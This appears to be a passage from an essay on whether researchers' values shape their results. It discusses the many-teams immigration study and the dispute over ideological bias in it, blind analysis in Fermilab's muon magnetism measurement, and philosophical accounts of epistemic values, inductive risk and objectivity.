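The critics of the hunting survey got different results from the same sources by coding them differently. We can't tell from one such dispute whether anyone's values were responsible. A better test would give many researchers the same data and the same question, ask about their politics first, and check whether their answers are correlated with their politics. The social scientists Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke ran an experiment that allows roughly this comparison, though they mainly wanted to measure how much researchers' results vary.

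*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes how 161 researchers in 73 teams tried to determine whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefit. Most were sociologists or political scientists. Before seeing any data, they gave their views on immigration laws in their own country, on a scale from 0 (should be tougher) to 6 (should be more relaxed).

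Every team then received figures on immigration and the same survey, which had asked people in 31 countries whether the government should be responsible for six things, including health care for the sick and decent housing for those who can't afford it. The teams first had to reproduce a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had found little sign that immigration reduces support for such policies. They then designed what they considered the best test and submitted a plan before running it. The organisers promised to make everyone a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get credit.

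One team decided that the data couldn't test the hypothesis and stopped, and another team's models produced no numbers. The remaining 71 teams, with 158 researchers, reported 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were negative and statistically significant, meaning that more immigration went with less support. Another 17 per cent were positive and significant, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. The teams also gave 89 verdicts on the hypothesis, because some judged it separately for two measures of immigration. They rejected it in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23, and called it untestable in 12.

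### How the same data gave different answers

No two teams made all the same major decisions. One team might measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad, which researchers call the stock, and another by net migration, the flow. The stock is more relevant if people react to having immigrants as neighbours, and the flow if they react to sudden arrivals. A team can't determine from the data which of these the hypothesis is about. Teams also had to choose which countries and years to include, and whether to analyse the six survey questions separately or combine them.

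Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, and tried to use them to explain why the estimates differed. These decisions, together with the researchers' skills and beliefs, explained less than 5 per cent of the variation. The organisers concluded that most of the variation came from small, idiosyncratic choices that researchers hardly notice making.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, finds this less alarming. With several measures of immigration and six of public support, the teams were really testing several hypotheses, so their results should have varied. Most estimates were also close to zero, as in the 2014 study, and much of the variation was among estimates from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the share of variation between teams at 11.2 per cent, but argue that this was still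 enough for the teams to reach contradictory conclusions, and that a published paper usually has only one main finding.

Someone who reads all 1,253 estimates will probably conclude that immigration has little effect on support, or that these data can't detect an effect, but a reader of a single team's paper could easily conclude otherwise. This variation alone isn't evidence that values matter, since researchers with identical politics might disagree just as much.

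### Politics and the choice of model

In 2022 the organisers reported that researchers' attitudes to immigration didn't explain their results. Breznau later went back to the data with the economist George Borjas, and in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau 2026) they argue instead that teams tended to find what suited their politics. This would support the empirical claim that values change results, though not the conceptual claim that they must.

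They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6 on the scale, and as anti-immigration if at least one had chosen 1 or 2. Two teams met both criteria and were counted as pro-immigration. They needed a looser rule for anti-immigration teams because few researchers wanted tougher laws. Nobody chose 0, and only 7.7 per cent chose 1 or 2.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
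|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Estimates | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| In the lowest tenth of all estimates, and significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| In the highest tenth of all estimates, and significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages are in the expected order but close together. The extremes differ more, although the percentages make that difference look more reliable than it is. The 11.9 per cent and the 2.8 per cent each represent about 16 estimates, and the 16 on the anti-immigration side came from at most nine teams.

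Borjas and Breznau then weighted the estimates so that teams with many models didn't dominate, and adjusted for each team's size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and, above all, academic disciplines. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The gap was smaller, at 0.040 with a standard error of 0.016, when the 31 pro-immigration teams were compared with all the others to avoid relying on just the nine anti-immigration teams.

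According to Borjas and Breznau, an estimate of 0.01 means that support rises by one percentage point when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. A gap of 0.085 is therefore very large. A tenth of the estimates were at or below −0.071, which implies that a ten-point rise in the immigrant share would cut support by at least 71 percentage points. Only about 80 per cent of people supported such programmes in the first place, so the most negative models are probably wrong, whatever the politics of the people who ran them.

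Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure
- whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for people in the same country and year resembling one another
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single choice mattered much, but some combinations tended to give high estimates and others low ones. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each of the 58 combinations the teams used, then compared these averages between the two kinds of team. The gap was 0.058, or 68 per cent of the full gap of 0.085.

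The 68 per cent is less informative than it sounds. With 58 combinations and only 71 teams, few teams can have shared a combination with many others. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages consist entirely of these teams' results. If such a team got low estimates for another reason, such as a mistake in its code, the calculation would still treat them as a result of its five choices.

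### Why the two papers disagree

The 2022 analysis tested whether researchers' attitudes predicted their estimates among teams with similar models. Borjas and Breznau object that if politics affects results by influencing which models researchers choose, this comparison removes that effect. Similarly, if drivers who are late for work crash more often because they speed, comparing only drivers travelling at the same speed may show no effect of lateness.

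The objection is sound, but it explains only part of the disagreement. The 2022 paper also reported simple correlations between researchers' attitudes and their teams' results, without holding the choice of model fixed, and these weren't significant either. The new result must therefore also depend on another difference between the two papers, such as the adjustment for discipline or the way Borjas and Breznau measured and weighted the estimates.

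It is also unclear how politics would have affected the choice of model, since the teams had submitted their plans in advance. But many of those plans were too vague to settle every detail, and the teams had already used some of the data to reproduce the 2014 study. Borjas and Breznau say they can't tell whether anyone chose a model, consciously or not, because of what it showed. They suggest a fairly innocent possibility, that researchers stop looking once they have a result that makes a good story. Abigail Stewart's team avoided this in its research on divorce by reexamining a finding it liked.

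### An association that appears only after adjustment

In their comment *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but concluded that the association is an artefact of questionable modelling. They criticised the coding of disciplines, the measure of the results and the weighting.

A post on the Stats and Society blog, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes some of their argument. They say the association is close to zero before adjustment and becomes significant only afterwards, a pattern statisticians call suppression. Suppression can be genuine. Suppose, for example, that ten anti-immigration and ten pro-immigration teams get these average estimates.

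| | Economists | Sociologists | All ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration | 0.02 (8 teams) | −0.03 (2 teams) | 0.01 |
| Pro-immigration | 0.05 (2 teams) | 0.00 (8 teams) | 0.01 |

The pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams get the same average estimate overall, but within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.03 higher. The overall averages match because economists get higher estimates than sociologists, and most of the anti-immigration teams are economists.

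For this to happen in the real data, the disciplines with more anti-immigration researchers would have to favour methods that produce higher estimates. Borjas and Breznau give a sensible general reason for adjusting, which is that disciplines differ in both politics and methods. Auspurg and Brüderl complain that Borjas and Breznau don't explain why those differences should hide the association rather than exaggerate it. Without such an explanation, suppression may only mean that the analysis adjusted for the wrong variables.

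Whether the unadjusted association is close to zero depends on how one measures politics. In their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report an association of 0.00 using each team's average answer on the immigration scale. When they instead compare pro- and anti-immigration teams, the weighted gap is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, and it doubles to 0.10 when they adjust for discipline alone. On the second measure, then, the adjustment widened an existing gap and turned a doubtful result into a significant one.

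The complaint about coding is more damaging. Many teams mixed disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau sorted them into fairly narrow categories. If a category contains only one team, adjusting for discipline leaves no other team to compare it with. For example, if the table above had included a single team of geographers, the adjustment would have attributed its whole result to geography, and its politics would not have affected the estimated gap. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, the coding effectively removed four teams with 80 estimates that contradicted the claim of ideological bias. When they recoded the disciplines to include those teams, the association was no longer significant.

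Auspurg and Brüderl also found no significant association when they used the 2022 paper's measure and weighting. That paper put the estimates on a standardised scale, whereas Borjas and Breznau describe theirs as changes in the probability of support. In all, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the association was significant in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

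Borjas and Breznau had run a similar check and got nearly the opposite result. The association was significant in 88 per cent of the 883 versions they tried, using a threshold of 10 per cent instead of the usual 5. Neither count is strong evidence. All the versions use the same 71 teams, so running hundreds of them is not like repeating the experiment hundreds of times, and each side chose which versions to include.

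In a related dispute, Auspurg suggested that researchers should check only "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) pointed out in *Reply to Auspurg* that people disagree about which models are justified. This disagreement makes it hard to settle such disputes by trying every reasonable analysis.

### The reply

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim that they made a coding error "simply false". They say that their critics presented no new evidence requiring a correction, and that the original paper already acknowledged its small sample. Whether to call the coding an error is partly a question of wording, since narrow categories can be a deliberate choice. But if the result depends on whether four of the 71 teams count, it is fragile whether or not the coding was an error.

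Another version of the reply, from Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased too, since they have published checks of more than ten studies and found problems in every one. If half of all findings in social science were robust, and the critics had picked ten studies at random, the chance of finding all ten fragile would be less than one in a thousand. But people who check others' work presumably pick studies that already look doubtful, so a long run of failures wouldn't be surprising. The critics' record also has no bearing on how these four teams should count.

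Still, the countercharge has some merit. If what researchers want to find can affect how they analyse immigration data, it can also affect how they check each other's work. People who check a study have as many choices to make as its authors did, and they may also stop once they find what they were looking for.

In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) mocks the standards of evidence in the exchange. In the first paper a star marked results significant at the 10 per cent level, and in the reply it marked results significant at the 20 per cent level, which he had never seen before. Some of his readers answered that economists have used the 10 per cent star for decades. The headline gap of 0.085 doesn't depend on the 10 per cent threshold, since its *p*-value was 0.008, but several of the supporting results do.

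Gelman also objects to treating an effect as zero just because it isn't significant. Even an estimate only one standard error from zero is some evidence of the direction of an effect, provided nobody selected it for that reason. So Auspurg and Brüderl have shown that the evidence for political bias is weak, not that the teams were unbiased. With only nine anti-immigration teams, some of which had just one member who wanted tougher laws, the experiment could easily have missed a modest bias. Some researchers may also have hidden their views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

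It would be a mistake to build much on the association in either direction.

 

Even if the association is real, politics explains little of the variation. In Borjas and Breznau's main analysis, politics, disciplines, skill, experience and team size together account for about 7 per cent of it. The best-supported finding is still the 2022 one, that competent people with the same data and question can get very different results. This is a problem for the view that the facts alone determine how to analyse them. But a defender of the value-free ideal can accept it, since the teams' choices may have come from training, habit or chance.

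### Which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want

Borjas and Breznau treat a positive estimate as the result pro-immigration researchers would like. They reason that social scientists see support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so a positive estimate makes immigration look good.

A reader of the Stats and Society post doubted this. The reader's libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, while many left-leaning academics hope for the opposite. The result a researcher wants therefore depends on their values about both immigration and welfare, but Borjas and Breznau's analysis uses only their values about immigration.

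The reader is right about the logic, but it may matter less in practice. Most of the participants were sociologists or political scientists, and probably few of them wanted a smaller welfare state. Mixing those few with the others would tend to hide a real bias rather than create a false one. A more serious problem, it seems, is that a finding of no effect is enough to answer the usual political worry that immigration undermines the welfare state. A pro-immigration researcher could have reproduced the 2014 result, been satisfied and stopped there, so it isn't obvious that her wishes would push her estimate above zero.

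The organisers also asked the researchers what they expected to find. About 55 per cent thought that immigration somewhat reduces support, and 37 per cent thought it has no effect. These expectations were almost uncorrelated with the researchers' politics (the correlation was −0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). They also had no significant effect on the estimates. If the association Borjas and Breznau reported is real, it probably doesn't arise because pro-immigration researchers expected different results.

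### Catching a mistake

An experiment on coding errors shows another way expectations can affect research. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, studied candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. As part of their application, the candidates had to write code to analyse data, and it was easy to make a particular simple mistake. Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether the mistake led to a result that looked normal or one that looked odd.

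Suppose candidates have to compare the wages of graduates and non-graduates in a file that uses 99999 to mark a missing wage. Anyone who forgets to remove those entries will treat them as enormous wages. If most of the missing wages belong to graduates, this mistake will make graduates seem to earn more, as everyone expects. If most belong to non-graduates, the same mistake will make graduates seem to earn less, and many candidates will go back to look for an error.

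Candidates were almost 20 per cent more likely to catch the error when it gave an unexpected result. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 100 caught the error when the result looked normal, about 60 would catch it when the result looked unexpected. Candidates were randomly assigned to see one result or the other, so the difference can't come from one group being better programmers. Borjas and Breznau couldn't rule out that problem in the same way.

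People can expect a result without wanting it. The candidates wanted the job, but they presumably didn't mind which result was correct. Checking odd results more carefully is also reasonable. Suppose 20 per cent of programs contain an error, half of the faulty programs give odd results, and only 10 per cent of the sound ones do. Then an odd result has a 56 per cent chance of coming from a faulty program, compared with 12 per cent for a normal-looking result, so someone with time to check only one should check the odd one.

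But this sensible habit leaves more mistakes in results that look right, so published research will tend to match researchers' existing beliefs too closely. A researcher with no moral or political values would have the same problem.

A researcher's wishes can have a similar effect if she checks for errors more carefully when a result disappoints her than when it pleases her. This is harder to defend, because disappointment, unlike surprise, is no sign that the code is wrong. In practice, wishes and expectations are hard to separate, since people often expect what they hope for. One remedy for both is blinding, which hides the result until the researcher has finished checking.

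### Judging other people's research

Evidence that politics affects how researchers *judge* studies is older and in some ways better, because experimenters can randomly assign the conclusion a reviewer sees. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments. In 1975, Stephen Abramowitz and his colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave significantly higher ratings to the version in which the activists had higher well-being.

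In 2022 Henning Finseraas and his colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between the majority population and minorities. Everyone saw the same research design, but only some saw a conclusion that supported left-liberal views. Those researchers rated the design more highly.

These experiments are good evidence that a study's conclusion affects how reviewers judge its methods, but weaker evidence that values are the reason. A left-leaning psychologist may have believed that earlier research showed activists to be well adjusted, and a reviewer who finds a conclusion implausible has some reason to suspect the methods behind it. To separate the effect of values from the effect of prior beliefs, an experimenter would need reviewers who hope for one result and expect another.

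The immigration experiment avoided this problem when participants scored one another's models. They read a description of each model without seeing its results or knowing whose it was, so they couldn't mark it down for reaching a conclusion they disliked. The moderate teams' models got the highest scores on average and the pro-immigration teams' the lowest, although nearly half of the participants strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau take the scores as a sign that strong views led to worse research. They acknowledge that the scorers may just have preferred conventional models, and that an unconventional model may be closer to the truth.

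## Measuring the muon's magnetism blind

The immigration researchers scored one another's models without seeing the results. Particle physicists often go further and hide a result from the people producing it, even when the answer has no obvious moral or political importance. The magnetism of the muon is a good example for a defender of value-free inquiry, because no one's income or health depends on it.

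### What the experiment measures

A muon is a short-lived particle much like an electron, but about 207 times as heavy. It behaves like a spinning magnet, and a number called *g* relates the magnet's strength to its spin. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory implied that *g* was exactly 2 for the electron, and the same reasoning applies to the muon. The real value is slightly higher because, according to quantum theory, other particles constantly appear and vanish around the muon and alter its magnetism. Physicists call (*g* − 2)/2 the anomaly, and for the muon it is about 0.00116592.

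Undiscovered particles would also contribute to the anomaly, so they may be responsible if the measured value differs from the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Physicists know the electron's anomaly about a thousand times more precisely, but the muon's is roughly 43,000 times more sensitive to most kinds of heavy new particle. Which measurement is more relevant therefore depends on the question. Physicists looking for new particles will usually prefer the muon, while those who want to know the strength of electromagnetism will use the electron.

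At Fermilab, near Chicago, physicists sent muons around a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. A muon's spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and physicists calculate the anomaly from the difference between the two rates. When a muon decays it releases a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the spin. The number of energetic positrons reaching the detectors therefore rises and falls as the spin turns, about 229,000 times a second. The physicists divide this frequency by a second one, measured from protons in water, which gives the strength of the magnetic field.

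### Hiding the clock

Measuring a frequency requires a clock. Fermilab physicists from outside the team set the exact rate of the clock in the detectors' electronics and kept it secret, as Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues explain in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025). The analysts could see the oscillation clearly but didn't know exactly how long a "second" on their clock lasted.

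Suppose the clock was secretly wrong by 10 parts per million. The disputed gap between measurement and theory was only about 2 parts per million, so an analyst couldn't tell whether her result agreed with the theory, contradicted it, or matched an earlier experiment. Each of the five groups analysing the oscillation also had its own secret offset, which kept them from adjusting their work towards one another's answers. Shortly before the end of the analysis, the groups switched to a common offset and compared results. The comparison exposed minor problems in two analyses, and fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The team learned the true clock rate only after it had finished and frozen every part of the calculation.

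Blinding doesn't remove every opportunity for bias. A fixed offset hides the answer, but an analyst can still see which method gives a higher frequency, so someone who wanted a high number could choose that method. Blinding works best against the habit of checking less carefully for errors once a result looks right.

Blinding doesn't prevent honest mistakes either. While working on the last three years of data, the team found three corrections to its earlier results, including one for a sign error. All three happened to shift the results in the same direction. But the team settled them before unblinding the new data, so it couldn't have chosen them to make the old and new results agree. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) also describes a batch of data that stood out from the rest. The team looked hard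 for a fault in the equipment, didn't find one, and kept the batch, which moved the result by 24 parts per billion.

The groups produced twenty values for the frequency, seven for the final average and thirteen as checks, and these agreed as closely as would be expected statistically. The 71 immigration teams agreed much less closely, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because the physicists all knew which quantity they were estimating, while the immigration teams first had to decide what "immigration" and "support" meant.

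### A gap that closed

Fermilab's first result was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021). A standard deviation here is the combined uncertainty of the measurement and the prediction. When the result was combined with that of an older experiment at Brookhaven, in New York, the gap was 4.2 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped they were seeing the effect of new particles. By the time of the final result, in June 2025, the gap had almost disappeared. That result had an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, which is like measuring a kilometre to within about an eighth of a millimetre.

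| In units of 10⁻¹¹ | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contribution from quarks | 6,931 ± 40 | 7,132 ± 61 |
| Predicted anomaly | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Measured anomaly | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |
| Gap | 251 ± 59 | 38 ± 63 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The measured value rose by about 10 units, while the prediction rose by 223. Nearly all of the prediction's increase came from the first row of the table, for which *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives both estimates. Quarks and the strong force that binds them account for only about 60 millionths of the anomaly, but their share is by far the hardest to calculate.

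Physicists have two main ways to estimate it. One uses data from experiments that collide electrons with positrons and count how often the collisions produce particles made of quarks, especially pairs of pions. A formula converts these counts into a contribution to the muon's anomaly. The other uses supercomputers to calculate the contribution directly from the theory of the strong force, with a grid, or lattice, of points in place of continuous space and time.

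The Muon *g* − 2 Theory Initiative, an international group that publishes a consensus prediction, used collision data in 2020 because lattice calculations weren't yet reliable enough. Then CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, found noticeably more pion pairs than earlier experiments. At the most important energy, its result differs from that of KLOE, an Italian experiment, by more than five standard deviations, according to *New precise measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026). A prediction based on CMD-3 alone is close to the measured anomaly, while one based on KLOE is well below it.

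Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) give the Initiative's response in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*. They concluded that the collision results conflicted too badly to average, and that there were "no scientific grounds" for excluding any of them. More than a dozen new papers had made the lattice calculations much more dependable. So they based the main contribution from quarks on those calculations alone and gave no estimate from collision data.

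The discrepancy therefore disappeared largely because physicists decided to rely on a different source. If they had kept the 2020 prediction, the gap between it and the final measurement would have been about 5.8 standard deviations.

### What happened in 2026

The decision looks better now than it did in 2025, though the disagreement among the collision experiments remains unexplained. A hybrid calculation by Boccaletti and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, combines lattice results with a small amount of collision data and has an uncertainty of 0.48 per cent, about half that of the 2025 lattice average. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reported in July that new calculations seemed to have settled the puzzle but clashed with other experiments. Zhang's *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via e⁺e⁻ measurements*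 (2026) notes that the collision results differ by far more than their stated uncertainties. Fermilab's final report says that physicists must resolve the conflict before they can make a firm comparison with theory.

In November the team behind BABAR, a Californian experiment that stopped taking data in 2008, published a new count of pion pairs. In *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section*, Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026) say they worked blind "in order not to be influenced by results from other experiments" or by theoretical prejudice. They hid six correction factors, some of which changed the numbers by several per cent. They first revealed the results for muon pairs, which theory predicts reliably, and revealed the pion results only after the muon results had matched the prediction.

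Over the energies that several experiments share, the new result is 1.4 standard deviations above BABAR's own 2009 result and 0.9 below CMD-3's. It therefore supports a larger contribution from quarks and a smaller gap. One weakness is that the team had already unblinded the analysis for preliminary results in 2025. It hid the factors again while making improvements, which may have kept members from knowing exactly how each change would affect the result, but they couldn't forget the number they had already seen.

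### The values behind the decision

No obvious moral or political value explains the choice of the lattice. Wishful thinking also seems unlikely, at least for physicists who had hoped for new particles, since the choice took away their best evidence. But the Initiative's members weren't blind. They posted their paper six days before Fermilab announced its final result, but they already knew the 2023 result, which was precise enough to show roughly where the final one would fall. Someone who wanted theory and experiment to agree could have known which estimate to prefer.

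They appealed to epistemic values. The collision experiments were inconsistent, and the lattice calculations had become accurate enough to use. Consistency and accuracy are both on Thomas Kuhn's list. The philosopher Ernan McMullin revised that list in the early 1980s, separating a theory's internal coherence from its consistency with the rest of accepted science and adding the power to unify subjects that had seemed unrelated. He was less sure about simplicity, which Kuhn had included.

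Kuhn argued that these standards work as values because they influence a choice without determining it. Two scientists can share all the standards and still disagree about how simple a theory is or how much simplicity matters. McMullin's example was the dispute between Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr over quantum theory. Bohr was impressed by its successful predictions, while Einstein thought it lacked simplicity and fitted badly with the rest of physics. In the muon case, a physicist who trusted experiments much more than computer calculations might have kept the collision data and widened the uncertainty, as the Initiative did with milder conflicts in 2020.

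### Norton's objection

The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to call these standards values. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (Norton 2012), he argues that they stand in for facts about the world. For example, astronomers preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's partly because it was simpler and more harmonious. In Ptolemy's system, it is a coincidence that the planets appear to wobble in step with one another. Copernicus could explain the wobbles as an effect of watching the planets from a moving Earth. On Norton's view, an astronomer who praised the harmony of Copernicus's system was really pointing to evidence of a common cause.

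He objects to the word "value" for two reasons. People usually value things for their own sake, whereas scientists want simplicity or consistency as a means of getting closer to the truth. People can also choose their values fairly freely, but not which standards lead to the truth. Reading entrails, for example, is a bad way to predict the future even if a community values it highly.

The muon case fits this account well. The Initiative distrusted the collision data because experiments measuring the same quantity should agree, and these disagreed by more than their stated errors allowed. It trusted the lattice calculations partly because several groups had reached similar answers. Their agreement is good evidence if the groups would probably have made different mistakes, but much weaker if they all relied on the same faulty method. Whether they did is a question of fact, and a physicist who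 answers it wrongly is mistaken regardless of her values.

However, Norton doesn't explain how to weigh these considerations while the facts are still uncertain, which is where Kuhn thought scientists could reasonably differ. Norton replies that Kuhn offers a false choice between an exact formula for choosing theories and no justification at all. Philosophers can show in particular cases that a standard leads towards the truth. Consistency does, because a theory that contradicts itself must be partly false. This is a good answer to the charge that the standards are arbitrary, but two careful physicists might still have weighed the lattice calculations differently in 2025.

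Part of the dispute is about what words mean. McMullin counted a standard as epistemic only if there was reason to think it promoted truth, and Norton calls that a serviceable definition. Norton also assumes that when people disagree about values, neither side has to be wrong. Moral realists deny this, and so does Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks experience can show that a value was mistaken.

His more important warning is that the word "values" makes an invalid argument tempting: scientists rely on consistency, consistency is a value, and therefore values run all through science, so there can be no special objection to moral and political ones. Showing that physicists used epistemic values to choose the lattice does not show that physics depends on politics.

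### Deadlines and caution

Critics of the value-free ideal answer that nobody can draw a clear line between epistemic values and other values. Some of the Initiative's choices are hard to classify. It wanted to publish a single number before Fermilab's announcement, and fully considered only papers that journals had accepted by 22 May 2025. It also left out an estimate based on another particle, the tau, because work on that estimate was unfinished. A deadline is a practical convenience that doesn't make a prediction more accurate, and a later one might have changed the lattice average slightly. McMullin himself accepted that practical limits on time and money affect when scientists stop testing, and that the border between practical and epistemic values can be hard to find.

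Deciding how cautious to be raises a similar problem. When the BABAR team combined its old and new results, it tried several ways of calculating the uncertainty. The methods gave almost the same central value but noticeably different uncertainties, and the team chose the most conservative. This policy is sensible, but it reflects a judgement that claiming too much precision is worse than claiming too little. One could call this judgement epistemic because overconfidence misleads other physicists, or practical because it concerns the consequences of a mistake.

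These examples blur the border, though some cases still fall clearly on one side, and they shouldn't much worry a defender of the ideal. The ideal was meant to keep out values that give someone a reason to want one answer. The same deadline applied to every paper, whatever it had found, and wider uncertainties don't favour any particular view of the muon.

### Five sigma

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if a result is at least five standard deviations ("five sigma") from what they would expect with nothing new. If there is nothing new, chance produces an excess that large about 3 times in 10 million. The 2021 result was 4.2 sigma, an excess that chance would produce about once in 75,000 times, and the Fermilab team didn't claim a discovery.

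Physicists have good epistemic reasons to be this strict. They often search for a new particle in many places at once. If they check 1,000 independent places where there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one three-sigma excess is about 74 per cent, but the chance of at least one five-sigma excess is about 3 in 10,000. They also know that their stated uncertainties may be too small. The main contribution from quarks shifted between 2020 and 2025 by five times its original uncertainty, so a gap of 5.8 sigma from the old prediction would have passed the test even if there were no new particle.

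In 2012, when physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, announced the Higgs boson, the statistician Tony O'Hagan circulated a question from his colleague Dennis Lindley about why they required such strong evidence. Lindley thought such an extreme standard made sense only if the particle had been very unlikely to exist or if a false announcement would have been disastrous, and neither seemed to be the case. His reasoning is the same as that behind the threshold formula in the dioxin debate. The philosopher Kent Staley, who took up the question in his study of the Higgs discovery, treats the announcement as a decision, so the physicists' aims and the consequences of error can affect how much evidence they should require.

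Many of those harms are internal to physics. If the Higgs had been a false alarm, theorists might have spent years explaining a particle that didn't exist, while experimenters designed machines to study it. Avoiding that wasted work helps physicists find the truth, so it could count as an epistemic value on Daniel Steel's definition. But a false announcement would also have embarrassed CERN in front of the governments that fund it. Money and reputation are social matters, even if physicists want them mainly to do more physics.

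So the argument from inductive risk applies to particle physics in a weak form. Physicists have to weigh possible mistakes when they set a standard of evidence, but they don't have to weigh cancers against jobs. Norton uses examples like this against Richard Rudner's version of the argument. Physicists accept that electrons have a certain spin without considering human consequences, because they can't foresee any. When a scientist advises a government about a bomb or a drug, Norton says, she makes ethical judgements as a member of society. This distinction may be too neat for toxicology, where a pathologist has to classify slides before there is anything to advise about, but it seems about right for the muon measurement.

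Richard Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities and let others decide also works better here than it did for rat livers. Physicists publish how many standard deviations separate the measurement from the prediction, so a reader who thinks five is too strict can apply a lower threshold. But the reader still depends on the physicists' choice of prediction. In 2021, a reader who accepted four standard deviations would have concluded that the muon's magnetism contradicted the Standard Model, because the stated uncertainty didn't allow for how badly the pion experiments would turn out to disagree.

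## Whether objectivity needs a coherent and correctable reality

When different experiments counted different numbers of pion pairs, physicists took it for granted that some of the counts were wrong. They assumed that colliding electrons and positrons produce pions at one true rate, whoever is counting. Some philosophers use the same assumption to explain how inquiry can be objective even though values guide it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

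1. Values influence which questions people ask, but the world determines which answers are right.
2. Reality is coherent, so true answers can't contradict each other, even if people with very different values found them.
3. If two answers do contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.
4. People can find and remove such errors by checking their answers against the world.
5. So inquiry can improve, whatever values people start with.

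Suppose a mining company and a farmer survey the same hill. The company wants coal and the farmer wants water, so they record different things, and neither map is wrong for leaving something out. But if the company marks solid rock forty metres below the barn and the farmer marks an underground stream there, they can't both be right, and drilling a hole would show what is there.

The argument needs reality to be coherent in the sense of being fairly stable and regular. Logic alone guarantees that truths don't contradict each other, but that isn't enough to make correction possible. If the hill rearranged itself every night, both maps might have been right on the day people drew them, and drilling today would reveal nothing about either. The argument doesn't need every truth to fit into a single theory.

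The first premise slightly oversimplifies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher argues that researchers decide at each stage whether the results so far make it worth going on, so their values affect the research repeatedly, not just when they first choose a question. This seems right, but each new question still has an answer that they don't choose.

### Where the argument comes from

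The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), compared four ways of settling an opinion. People can cling to what they already think, like the friend who begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. They can let a church or state decide. They can believe whatever seems agreeable to reason, as Plato did when he matched the distances between the heavenly spheres to the lengths of strings that make harmonious chords. Peirce thought these three eventually fail, because people meet others who believe something else and realise that their own beliefs depend on an accident of upbringing.

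The remaining method is science, in which something "upon which our thinking has no effect" determines what we believe. Peirce assumed that real things don't depend on what anyone thinks of them and that they affect our senses in regular ways, so anyone with enough experience who reasoned enough about it would reach the same conclusion. In a manuscript on the same theme, he wrote that every investigator assumes he will end in one "predestinated" belief, whatever he thought at the start.

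Johannes Kepler, for example, started with the strange idea that the spacing of the planets followed the five regular solids, such as the cube. He believed it largely because he found it beautiful. Peirce describes him blundering through twenty-two hypotheses about the orbit of Mars before he found the right one. Kepler gave up one promising theory because it put Mars about a quarter of the full moon's width from where observers had seen it.

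Karl Popper made refutation the centre of his account of science. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it, so scientists learn most by trying to show that their theories are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that a scientific statement is objective if different people can test it. On this view, objectivity depends much more on what other people can check than on the scientist's character.

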